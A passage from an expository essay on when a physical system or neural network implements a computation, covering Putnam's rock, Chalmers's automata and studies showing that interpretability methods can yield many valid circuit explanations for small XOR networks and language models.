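Chalmers's main remedy is to divide the automaton's state into parts. Each state of his "combinatorial-state automaton" is a list of values, and a rule determines each new value from the old ones and any input. To implement the automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each value, and the regions must interact according to the rule for every combination of values.

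A two-digit binary counter shows how much this adds. The counter goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11, then starts again. If we treat each pair of digits as a single state, the counter is a cycle of four states, and a clock implements it. As a combinatorial-state automaton, the counter has a more specific rule. The right digit changes at every step, and the left digit changes only when the right digit is 1. A physical system that implements this rule must hold each digit in its own region. If we set the right digit's region to 0 and leave the left digit's region alone, the left digit must stay the same at the next step. A clock whose four positions we have named 00, 01, 10 and 11 has no such regions to set. This requirement, like an interchange intervention, concerns what happens when one internal value changes and the others don't.

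Chalmers tries to defeat his own definition by giving every region an input memory. This fails if each region records only its own past and the inputs, because the next value in one region usually has to depend on the values in others. The attempt succeeds if each region records the previous contents of all the regions, but the records then grow too fast for any real system. With three regions, they triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. Such a system is still logically possible. Chalmers thinks a better definition would exclude it, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

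The definition may also be too strict, because it requires each value to have its own physical region. Many computers use virtual memory, which can move a stored value from one physical location to another. Without the requirement, though, an analyst could say that the left digit is 1 whenever the clock is at its third or fourth position, and that the right digit is 1 whenever it is at its second or fourth. The clock would then count as having two digits even though it doesn't have two parts. A 2025 theorem relies on a similar freedom in neural networks, where one variable may correspond to a complicated combination of many activations.

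### Restrictions on grouping

Many people's first objection is that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" isn't a natural state. Chalmers doubted in 1996 that this objection could be made precise. He saw no objective boundary between natural and unnatural states that the objection could rely on, and he thought it needed one if having a mind is an objective matter. Shagrir reports that Chalmers later mentioned naturalness as a possible extra condition, though still without a clear formulation.

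Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 that the physical states grouped together should be similar to one another. Putnam's grouping fails this test if the rock is slowly warming, because s3 is grouped with s1 and s7 in A but is more similar to s2 and s4, which belong to B. But physical similarity is an awkward standard for computers. A computer may store a 1 as an electric charge in its memory and as a magnetised spot on a disc. These have little in common physically but count as the same value because the rest of the machine treats them alike. Dewhurst's account, which identifies a gate's computation by its specific voltages, has the same drawback.

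Matthias Scheutz would take the groupings from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory. Copeland requires that the labels not be chosen after the event. Putnam's labels fail this test because nobody can assign them without knowing what both the rock and the automaton do. We would need to have done a calculation already to read its result off the rock. The online essay *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* also rejects these arguments on grounds of computational complexity, the study of how much work a calculation takes.

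Another option is to require that the physical states represent the automaton's states. That would exclude the rock, but it brings back the unresolved question of what representation is.

Shagrir thinks Chalmers has gone a long way towards solving the problem. He distinguishes the strong claim that every object implements every automaton from the weak claim that every object implements some automaton. The weak claim is harmless, because a rock that warms up in the sun implements an automaton that goes from "cool" to "warm", and this doesn't make it a word processor. Shagrir says that anyone who still holds the strong claim needs a new proof that satisfies the added conditions, and he knows of none. He also cites critics, including Mark Sprevak, who argue that Chalmers's account is little improvement without further limits on grouping. The critics have a point about the definition, but Chalmers's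 conditions are enough to defeat Putnam's proof that an actual rock implements every automaton.

Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues in *Computation in Context* that even if every system implements every computation, saying that a system implements a particular one can still be informative, because the context supplies a specific way of regarding the system. Once that way of regarding it is fixed, whether the system implements a given computation is a substantial question. This argument doesn't deny that a rock implements many computations, but it makes them irrelevant to most conversations about computers.

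### Why the gate survives these restrictions

None of these restrictions on mapping settles whether the gate computes AND or OR. Both labellings cover all four combinations of inputs, including any that never occur, and engineers can choose either before switching the gate on. Both group similar voltages together, and under both, each input and output has its own wire. The rock's mapping looks illegitimate because someone made it to fit a single run, whereas both descriptions of the gate are legitimate, and an engineer could use either to build a working machine.

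The conference abstract *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* separates two problems that philosophers often treat as one. The first is that implementation may be too easy, so that even rocks count as implementing computations. The second is individuation, or what makes a computation the one it is. The gate is an example of the second problem, which stricter rules about implementation don't solve.

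The second problem also arises in larger devices. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, argues that the theories designed to exclude Putnam's rock still allow a single system to implement several complex automata at the same time. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement more than one automaton. He holds that each description is objectively true or false, though which one we use may depend on our purposes.

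## A small XOR network with more than 45,000 valid explanations

For a small enough neural network, a computer can count the explanations that pass the tests interpretability researchers use. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks trained on XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found more than 45,000 passing explanations for one network.

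Méloux and colleagues ask whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that exactly one explanation qualifies for a given network, behaviour and set of criteria. The idea comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. For example, if we can observe only the sum of two fixed numbers, we can identify the sum but not the numbers, however many times we observe it.

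### Starting from the circuit or from the algorithm

An explanation, in their sense, consists of an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. Researchers can look for either one first.

In the "where-then-what" strategy, the researcher first finds a circuit by keeping some of the network's connections, cutting the rest, and checking whether what remains gives the same answers. The criterion is circuit error, which measures how far the circuit's behaviour departs from the full network's. The researcher then interprets the circuit by assigning a logic gate to each neuron and an encoding to its activations. The criterion for this step is mapping consistency, which requires the encoded activations to match the values the gates would produce.

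In the "what-then-where" approach, the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm, such as a formula for XOR, and looks for the neurons that carry each of its variables. The researcher judges the match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), as in the swaps on the small AND network.

Researchers who study large models have to use search methods that may miss some candidates. Méloux and colleagues avoided this by choosing a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. Its 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections can each be kept or cut, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 candidates, and XOR has only four input combinations, so a computer can test them all.

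The search found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Starting from the algorithm gave fewer explanations, but still more than one. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 minimal mappings (those with no unnecessary neurons) with perfect IIA.

### Two formulas that fit the same activations

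Two ways of writing XOR show how a network can have so many valid explanations. One is "either but not both", (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). The other is "one without the other", (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). They give the same answer for every input but have different intermediate values.

We can build a network by hand that fits both. Its first hidden layer passes on a and b and also computes c, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The second hidden layer and the output are:

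h₁ = 2a + b − 2c

h₂ = 1 + b − 2c

score = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5

As before, a score above 0 counts as true.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | Score | h₁ above 0.5: a OR b | h₂ below 0.5: a AND b | h₁ above 1.5: a AND NOT b | h₂ above 1.5: b AND NOT a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

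Each unit takes three values, which the analyst must group into two. If we group h₁'s middle value with the high one, h₁ carries "a OR b". If we group it with the low one, h₁ carries "a AND NOT b". Both formulas match h₁'s activations on all four inputs, so both satisfy mapping consistency. The same choice arises for h₂, and it also determined whether Shagrir's three-voltage device was an AND gate or an OR gate.

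Neither formula correctly predicts the result of every swap. Suppose we take h₁ from the input 0, 1 and put it into a run on 0, 0. The score is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the network outputs true. "Either but not both" predicts this, but "one without the other" predicts false. If we instead take h₁ from 0, 0 and put it into a run on 0, 1, the score is again 0.5, but only "one without the other" predicts true. Over all 32 swaps of a single value, "either but not both" is right 28 times and "one without the other" 24 times. We could describe the network better by keeping all three values of each unit and saying that the network adds them.

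Both formulas can also pass every swap. In one such network, the first hidden layer computes a OR b, a AND b, and a copy of a. The second hidden layer has two units, which are on only when "a OR b" is 1 and "a AND b" is 0. One also needs the copy of a to be 1, and the other needs it to be 0. The output is true if either unit is on. On ordinary runs, these two units carry "a AND NOT b" and "b AND NOT a". Swapping the OR and AND values in the first layer has exactly the effects that "either but not both" predicts, and swapping values in the second layer has exactly the effects that "one without the other" predicts. An analyst who looked only for a perfect IIA would find two algorithms, but they don't conflict, because the network computes the variables of one formula and then those of the other.

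### How many of the explanations conflict

Méloux and colleagues describe the explanations they found as incompatible. Some of them must be if the same neuron computes OR under one interpretation and "a AND NOT b" under another. But the totals don't show how many pairs of explanations differ in a way an experiment could check.

Relabelling alone can produce many explanations. If we swap 0 and 1 for one hidden unit, its OR becomes NOR, and the gates that take its output change to compensate. With six hidden units, every algorithm has 2⁶ = 64 such versions, which differ only in the way the two descriptions of the two-voltage gate do. Circuits can also differ by a connection that hardly matters. The 159 mappings involve only two algorithms, so they differ mostly in where they locate the algorithm, and two locations can both be correct if the network holds the same value in both places.

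The figure of 45,000 therefore probably overstates how many explanations really conflict. Even one real conflict would still show that the criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues think this matters if interpretability is supposed to provide understanding, but perhaps not if people only want to predict or control a network.

Work on language models gives a clearer case of circuits that differ without conflicting. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from earlier in a sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C they would produce D. For each model, the researchers ran three automatic circuit searches on each of five sets of inputs, which ranged from common tokens (words or pieces of words) to rare ones. This gave 75 circuits in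 total.

The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, which could suggest separate mechanisms, but connections found with one set of inputs also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between common and rare tokens also showed that the values were interchangeable. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the methods distinguished the two mechanisms.

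*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits that come from different but defensible choices of analysis and finds the opposite, that they are not functionally interchangeable. Both results can be true, because Makou and colleagues varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed. Researchers who find two circuits for one behaviour have to test whether each can replace the other, because comparing their connections doesn't show this.

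### Stricter tests

Weak criteria may be part of the reason there are so many explanations. A circuit needs only four correct answers to have zero error on XOR, and in the hand-built network, some formulas pass mapping consistency but fail swaps. However, the 159 mappings had already passed the stricter swap test, and allowing freer mappings, such as non-linear ones, could only increase that number.

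The forum series *Which Circuit is it?* tries several more tests on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two units. *How far can observation take us* confirms that many of the network's circuits have perfect accuracy, including some that are not parts of one another. It then compares the two best candidates, numbered 34 and 44, on inputs other than the original four. Adding noise made every circuit sometimes disagree with the full network, but didn't clearly distinguish the two candidates. Scaling the inputs, such as from 0, 1 to 0, 10, didn't distinguish them either.

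The results also depended on how the network was trained. The original network was trained on noisy inputs. In a second network, trained almost without noise, circuit 44 did better than circuit 47 on noisy inputs but worse on scaled ones. An analyst would have to decide which kind of input matters more before choosing between the circuits.

Changing internal values helped a little to distinguish the circuits. In *Poking and editing the circuits*, circuit 34 followed the full network slightly more closely than circuit 44 when values inside the circuit changed within their normal range. Extreme values inside the circuit didn't help because nearly every circuit passed. With extreme values outside the circuit, every circuit failed, even though a neuron left out of an explanation should have little effect on the behaviour.

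*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* uses four tests that mix values from two runs, a clean one and a corrupted one:

| Test | Change | A good circuit should |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Put the circuit's clean values into the corrupted run | bring back the clean answer |
| Necessity | Put the circuit's corrupted values into the clean run | lose the clean answer |
| Completeness | Put clean values for everything outside the circuit into the corrupted run | leave the clean answer missing |
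| Independence | Put corrupted values for everything outside the circuit into the clean run | keep the clean answer |

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only circuit 34 had the highest scores for completeness and independence, which test whether the rest of the network matters. This is a good reason to add those two tests to the usual ones, although the evidence comes from a single tiny network. The scores also determined only which neurons belong in the circuit, since versions of circuit 34 with the same neurons but different connections all scored the same.

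### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

An analyst could prefer the simplest circuit or algorithm, just as scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data, but which one is simplest depends on what the analyst counts. "Either but not both" uses four operations (OR, AND, NOT and AND), while "one without the other" uses five. If AND NOT counts as a single gate, both formulas use three. If XOR is an allowed gate, one gate is enough, and neither formula is the simplest.

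Counting connections doesn't always single out one circuit. In the forum's XOR network, two circuits with perfect accuracy had the same number of connections, arranged differently. The smallest possible size also varies between networks that behave identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. They were trained to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd, which extends XOR to longer inputs. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of units that could be swapped with a success rate above 90% had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An explanation of one of these networks therefore may not apply to another.

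An analyst could also train the network to be simple. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, tests this on small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Methods that encourage sparsity, such as penalizing large weights, correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit.

*Interpreting LM Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses simplicity to search for explanations rather than to choose among finished ones. Its method divides a network's parameters into components, favouring those that give short descriptions while remaining faithful to how the network works. This may well leave fewer candidates, but the preference for short descriptions needs its own justification, because training a network for accuracy doesn't specifically favour the algorithm that is shortest to write down.

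### Wider networks and harder tasks

Méloux and colleagues found even more valid explanations in networks with layers wider than three units. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of their networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks still had multiple explanations when the researchers changed the length of training or added noise.

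Networks that learned several Boolean tasks at once, up to four, had fewer explanations. This is probably because learning more tasks leaves fewer spare units, which would let a network do the same computation in several ways. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* similarly reports that wider hidden layers contained significantly more equivalent circuits, and that networks trained on simpler tasks had a single causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits. Greater width and harder tasks therefore have opposite effects, and large models combine great width with very hard tasks. Méloux and colleagues also searched the end of a larger network that classifies digits and found 3,209 valid circuits.

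Nobody can list every interpretation of a language model, so studies of larger models have mostly focused on circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2, an early language model, on a standard task in which a sentence mentions two people and the model has to name the one who receives something. They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Each circuit chose the correct name every time with all other connections set to zero. They also found a circuit of just three connections, but none of the three was essential, because they could still find another good circuit after removing any one of them.

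Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in normal operation, but their own figures make this less certain. When they removed the circuit of 1,158 connections, the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 connections, yet it chose the correct name only 46.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. So the other circuit doesn't just keep working when the first is removed. It works when nearly all other connections are switched off, which never happens when GPT-2 runs normally, and an optimiser that can switch thousands of connections on and off may be building a mechanism as well as finding one. Chen and colleagues also note that their circuits differ in kind from those of Méloux and colleagues, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

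The choice of search data and settings adds further uncertainty. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that researchers should treat a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate and check how much it changes with a new sample of inputs. This check would reveal unstable circuits, but a search could return the same circuit every time and still miss equally good ones.

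*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) avoids the search problem by testing every subset of a small group of neurons. It builds on a Goodfire demonstration in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used three smaller models, each with between one and two billion parameters, and questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 influential neurons with those from a question about the first step alone. This often made the model prefer the first step's answer ("France") to the final one ("Paris"), while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

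Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. A few neurons were often enough to change the model's preferred answer. For 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer on their own. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the models were less confident, but for only 4 of the 13 on which they were more confident. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because the cutoff between less and more confident was chosen after seeing one model's results. Still, it suggests that a weak preference is easy to overturn in many ways. If so, some of the alternatives reflect how close the model was to changing its answer, not how many mechanisms it has.

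A separate experiment by Yavuz shows how much the choice of intervention matters. In a small model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question. The model depended on these neurons, but they carried no detectable information about the city. The zeroing result alone would normally count as good evidence that they help to recall capitals.

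## Matching one trained network to any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues counted explanations of the XOR network by matching each variable of an algorithm to particular neurons. In most trained networks, though, each variable is spread across several neurons, and each neuron helps encode several variables. Researchers must therefore combine activations to find a variable, and they have to decide which combinations to allow. If they allow every combination, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task, under fairly weak assumptions.

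### Finding an algorithm by rotating activations

Much of the research on this problem uses the task that the hand-built network with three shapes solved, which is to judge whether two pairs stand in the same relation. This same-or-different task comes from psychology. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can. Geiger and colleagues recount that some researchers argued the task requires symbols and that neural networks would never generalise on it. Later experiments showed that networks with ordinary training do generalise to new objects if each object is given to the network as a pattern of several numbers.

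That result left open whether the networks had learned the algorithm psychologists had in mind, which checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* found that they had. If we treat a layer's activations as the coordinates of a point, we can rotate the axes so that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. After a suitable rotation, some of the new coordinates behaved like the variable "the first pair matches", although no group of neurons did.

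A rotation is one kind of alignment map. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that turns a layer's list of d activations, h, into another list of d numbers, z = φ(h). The analyst divides z into blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for whatever is left over. To swap a variable, the analyst computes z for the base and for the source, copies the variable's block from the source's z into the base's, converts the result back into activations with φ⁻¹, and runs the rest of the network. Because φ is invertible, z contains exactly the same information as h.

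The small AND network shows why this helps. Swapping h₁ itself from "true, false" into "false, true" gave a score of −0.05, which contradicted the natural algorithm. We can instead use this map:

z₁ = (0.5h₁ − 0.05h₂) / 0.2225

z₂ = (0.45h₂ − 0.05h₁) / 0.2225

For the base "false, true", h is (0.05, 0.5) and z is (0, 1). For the source "true, false", h is (0.45, 0.05) and z is (1, 0). Copying z₁ from the source makes the base's z equal to (1, 1). Converting this z back to h gives (0.5, 0.55) and a score of 0.05, so the network outputs true, as the algorithm requires.

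In a larger network, nobody knows the right map in advance. A method called distributed alignment search fixes the size of the blocks and starts with an arbitrary φ. It then adjusts φ, but not the network's weights, by gradient descent until swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The analyst then measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on swaps that the search didn't use. The search therefore optimises the same quantity that the analyst later uses as evidence. That does little harm if φ is too simple to compute any part of the algorithm itself, and a rotation is quite simple.

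### Why a perfect map exists

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits φ to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without a limit. Their Theorem 1 covers any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
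2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some activations that make the rest of the network rank that output first, without a tie.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron to itself, the layers come in an order that suits the algorithm, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
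5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

Given these assumptions, there is an alignment map under which every swap has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts. The theorem covers swaps of values that arise on real inputs, including inputs on which the analyst has already made swaps, but not swaps of values that no run could produce.

"Any algorithm" here means any algorithm for the task that the network solves, since the network and the algorithm must give the same outputs on ordinary inputs. The theorem therefore applies only to different ways of computing those outputs, and a network that computes AND can't be matched to an algorithm for OR under the same encoding.

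Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are realistic. They prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly satisfies the second. The third can fail in theory, because a language model with a large vocabulary may be unable to rank some tokens first. Earlier research suggests this rarely happens in practice.

A network that outputs the sum of three integers, x + y + z, illustrates the idea of the proof. We number all the possible inputs, so that input 1 is (1, 2, 3) and input 2 is (10, 0, 0), for example. At one layer, the map φ has to supply two coordinates, one for a variable and one spare. We define φ to turn the activations for input 1 into (1, 1), those for input 2 into (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate alone now identifies the input, and the input determines the value of every variable in every algorithm.

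Next, the analyst copies the first coordinate from input 2 into input 1. The result is (2, 1), which never occurs in an ordinary run, so the analyst can choose which activations φ⁻¹ returns for it. If the algorithm adds x and y first, the swap should produce 10 + 3 = 13, so the analyst picks activations that make the rest of the network output 13. If the algorithm adds y and z first, the swap should produce 1 + 0 = 1, so the analyst picks activations that give 1. The same procedure works for every other mixed pair.

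The analyst never runs out of activations to pick. If some activations make the network output 13 without a tie, a small enough change to them won't alter the top-ranked output, so a region of activations around them also leads to 13. That region contains uncountably many points, which is enough for the countably many mixed pairs. The full proof repeats the construction for each layer and then extends the map to activations that never arise.

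In this construction, the network provides little more than a set of activations for each output. Whoever fills in φ⁻¹ has to run the algorithm on every mixed pair, much as someone had to test for primes to label the records in Chalmers's machine. Geiger and colleagues consider the theorem an even stronger argument of the kind Putnam made about the rock.

Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting. It guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a search could find one from limited examples or that this map would work on other inputs. The proof also relies on exact real numbers, whereas a computer stores each activation with limited precision. Whether the result matters in practice therefore depends on which maps a search can find.

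### Which maps a search can learn

Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiments on the same-or-different task with three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so each variable must correspond to a set of neurons. The linear map is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network. Each of its layers changes one half of the numbers by an amount that depends on the other half, so subtracting the same amount undoes the change. Making this network deeper or wider makes the map more flexible.

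The network under study had three hidden layers of 16 units and answered more than 99% of the test questions correctly. Sutter and colleagues compared it with three algorithms:

| Algorithm | What it stores | How it reaches the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both pairs | Whether the first pair matches, and whether the second does | Compares the two results |
| First pair | Whether the first pair matches | Compares this with the second pair in a single step |
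| First object | A copy of the first object | Does all the comparing in a single step |

The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, IIA for the both-pairs and first-pair algorithms fell substantially in the third layer. An analyst who used only linear maps might conclude that the network compares the pairs early and no longer keeps the results separate by the third layer. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer for both algorithms, so the results no longer supported that conclusion.

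For the first-object algorithm, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which is about chance on a yes-or-no task. The theorem might suggest that a perfect map should exist here too, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why none was found. Among 1,280,000 random inputs, no two produced the same activations, which suggests that the network had not lost all information about the first object. The difficulty was that inputs with the same two comparison results produced activations that were very close together. In the third layer, the closest such activations were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest activations for inputs that differed in at least one result were about 0.015 apart, roughly 45 times as far. In the raw inputs, the ratio was only about two.

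To recover the first object, a map would have to separate activations that the network had almost merged. The non-linear map did this for 1,000 training examples, reaching over 99% IIA, but never exceeded 55% on the full training set. So a flexible map's failure can still be evidence against an algorithm if the map's size is limited. Geiger and colleagues point to the difficulty of learning such maps when discussing how contrived the theorem's mappings are. However, that difficulty mainly concerned the first-object algorithm, and the search worked well for the other two.

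Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible map reached more than 80% IIA for the both-pairs algorithm. The theorem doesn't apply here, because an untrained network doesn't solve the task. The map probably scored well because each test involves a swap, which lets the map write in activations that lead to the right answer. As training went on, simpler maps also achieved high scores.

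Sutter and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, using the name-completion task on which Chen and colleagues tested GPT-2. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm stores one fact, whether the giver is the first or second person introduced, and then names the other person. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task.

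With a non-linear map, untrained models of all four sizes matched the algorithm perfectly. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before that step. Scores were lower for the two smallest models after full training, when they still couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training these models' activations had become too alike for the map to extract the necessary information. With linear maps, scores rose roughly in step with the largest model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training, though they sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy.

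The search didn't always succeed. Sutter and colleagues repeated the comparison on five training runs of the largest model. One run never learned the task, and they found no good map for another that did. They attributed the second failure to imperfect training of the map, since they had not tuned its settings extensively.

### Networks with a known algorithm

High scores for untrained networks suggest that flexible maps find too much. A more direct test needs a network whose algorithm is known, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. In this task the network sees three pairs of objects. Let a, b and c stand for "the first pair matches", "the second pair matches" and "the third pair matches". The correct answer can be written in two ways:

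(a AND b) OR (b AND c)

b AND (a OR c)

The formulas give the same answer on every ordinary input, but they compute different intermediate values. Suppose that no pairs match in the base and all three match in the source. In the first formula, copying "a AND b" from the source makes the answer true. In the second, copying b leaves the answer false because "a OR c" is still false, and copying "a OR c" leaves it false because b is still false.

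Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow each formula under swaps, using the same approach that raised the small AND network's IIA to 100%. They then froze the weights and searched for both formulas in the second hidden layer:

| Network trained to use | Map | IIA for (a AND b) OR (b AND c) | IIA for b AND (a OR c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a AND b) OR (b AND c) | Linear | about 100% | about 75% |
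| (a AND b) OR (b AND c) | Non-linear | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| b AND (a OR c) | Linear | about 65% | about 100% |
| b AND (a OR c) | Non-linear | about 100% | about 100% |

The linear map identified the right formula both times, while the non-linear map barely distinguished between the formulas. This is strong evidence against unrestricted maps but weaker evidence for linear ones, because the training method, unlike ordinary training, made each network store its variables in particular neurons, where a linear map was certain to find them.

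Some networks store information in ways that a linear map would miss. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks represent each symbol as a direction in activation space and its position in the sequence as the distance along that direction, so two occurrences of the same symbol lie on the same line. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear form in a large pretrained language model, though some variables need several dimensions.

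Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. An analyst who allows only a strict class of maps may miss what a network does, while one who allows a loose class will find whatever algorithm they propose. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. They advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear variables, and otherwise examining the trade-off case by case. Researchers who used probes argued similarly over how powerful a probe should be and never resolved the question. The Othello network illustrates how the two problems are connected, because a simple probe succeeded there only after researchers relabelled the discs.

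### Keeping the permissive definition

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it refutes their account of implementation. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even if the mapping between them is very complicated, because they take causal explanation to be about control and about what would happen if things were different. A perfect alignment map provides both, since an analyst can use it to work out how to set each variable and what the network will then do. They think the proof can even serve as a method for gaining that control.

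They separate this from the question of whether the algorithm explains the network well. Their example is the circuit, mentioned earlier, whose second internal value already holds the final answer. It uses the operation XNOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. For four binary inputs, A₁ to A₄, the psychologists' algorithm is:

B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)

B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)

C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

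The circuit has the same output but stores different values:

D₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)

D₂ = XNOR(XNOR(A₁, A₂), XNOR(A₃, A₄))

C = D₂

D₁ equals B₁, but no part of the circuit stores B₂, the result for the second pair. We can still recover it as B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂), because applying XNOR twice with the same value cancels out. The map from (D₁, D₂) to (B₁, B₂) is therefore invertible, so both contain the same information.

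Suppose we want to set B₁ to 0, so that the circuit acts as if the first pair differed. In the algorithm, this leaves B₂ unchanged and makes the output XNOR(0, B₂), the opposite of B₂. In the circuit, setting D₁ to 0 isn't enough. If all four inputs are 1, then D₁, D₂ and B₂ are all 1. Changing only D₁ leaves D₂ at 1, so the output stays at 1 when it should be 0. The recovered value of B₂ also changes from XNOR(1, 1) = 1 to XNOR(0, 1) = 0, when it should stay at 1.

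To keep B₂ equal to XNOR(A₃, A₄) while D₁ is 0, D₂ has to satisfy XNOR(0, D₂) = XNOR(A₃, A₄). XNOR with 0 reverses a value, so D₂ must be the opposite of XNOR(A₃, A₄), which is XOR(A₃, A₄). Setting B₁ to 0 therefore requires two changes:

| Internal value | Original rule | Rule that sets B₁ to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ | XNOR(A₁, A₂) | always 0 |
| D₂ | XNOR(XNOR(A₁, A₂), XNOR(A₃, A₄)) | XOR(A₃, A₄) |

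With all four inputs at 1, D₂ is now 0, the output is 0, and the recovered B₂ is XNOR(0, 0) = 1, as intended. To set B₁ to 1 instead, we would fix D₁ at 1 and replace D₂'s rule with XNOR(A₃, A₄). The right edit also depends on earlier edits. If we had already set B₂ to 1, then setting B₁ to 0 would require D₂ to be 0 for every input.

So an edit that is supposed to concern only the first pair installs a new comparison of the second pair, which is probably why it seems wrong to say that the circuit runs the algorithm. Allowing only linear maps would rule this out, because if we write true as 1 and false as −1, B₂ is D₁ multiplied by D₂, and no weighted sum of the two can reproduce that product.

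Geiger and colleagues prefer not to build that restriction into the definition. They say it would be hard to ask for more than the permissive definition if we wanted to explain only a fixed list of inputs and outputs for one network at one moment. But in practice, researchers see only a sample of a network's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, including after further training. The task itself also usually has vague boundaries.

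Their example is a child who succeeds on the same-or-different task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and who can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child really compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, because the arrows only need to reach the part that compares the second pair. If "the second pair matches" is only a combination of other values that an analyst put together, the fact that it works for faces gives little reason to expect it to work for arrows.

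Their criterion may favour an algorithm that fits less well. Suppose a network follows the both-pairs algorithm except on one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. An algorithm with a special rule for that pair would match the network exactly. But the network's internal value would then be correct by that algorithm's standard, so we couldn't say that the network had wrongly treated the objects as the same. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may explain more although it fits less well, for instance if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and corrects it.

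### Prediction as a test

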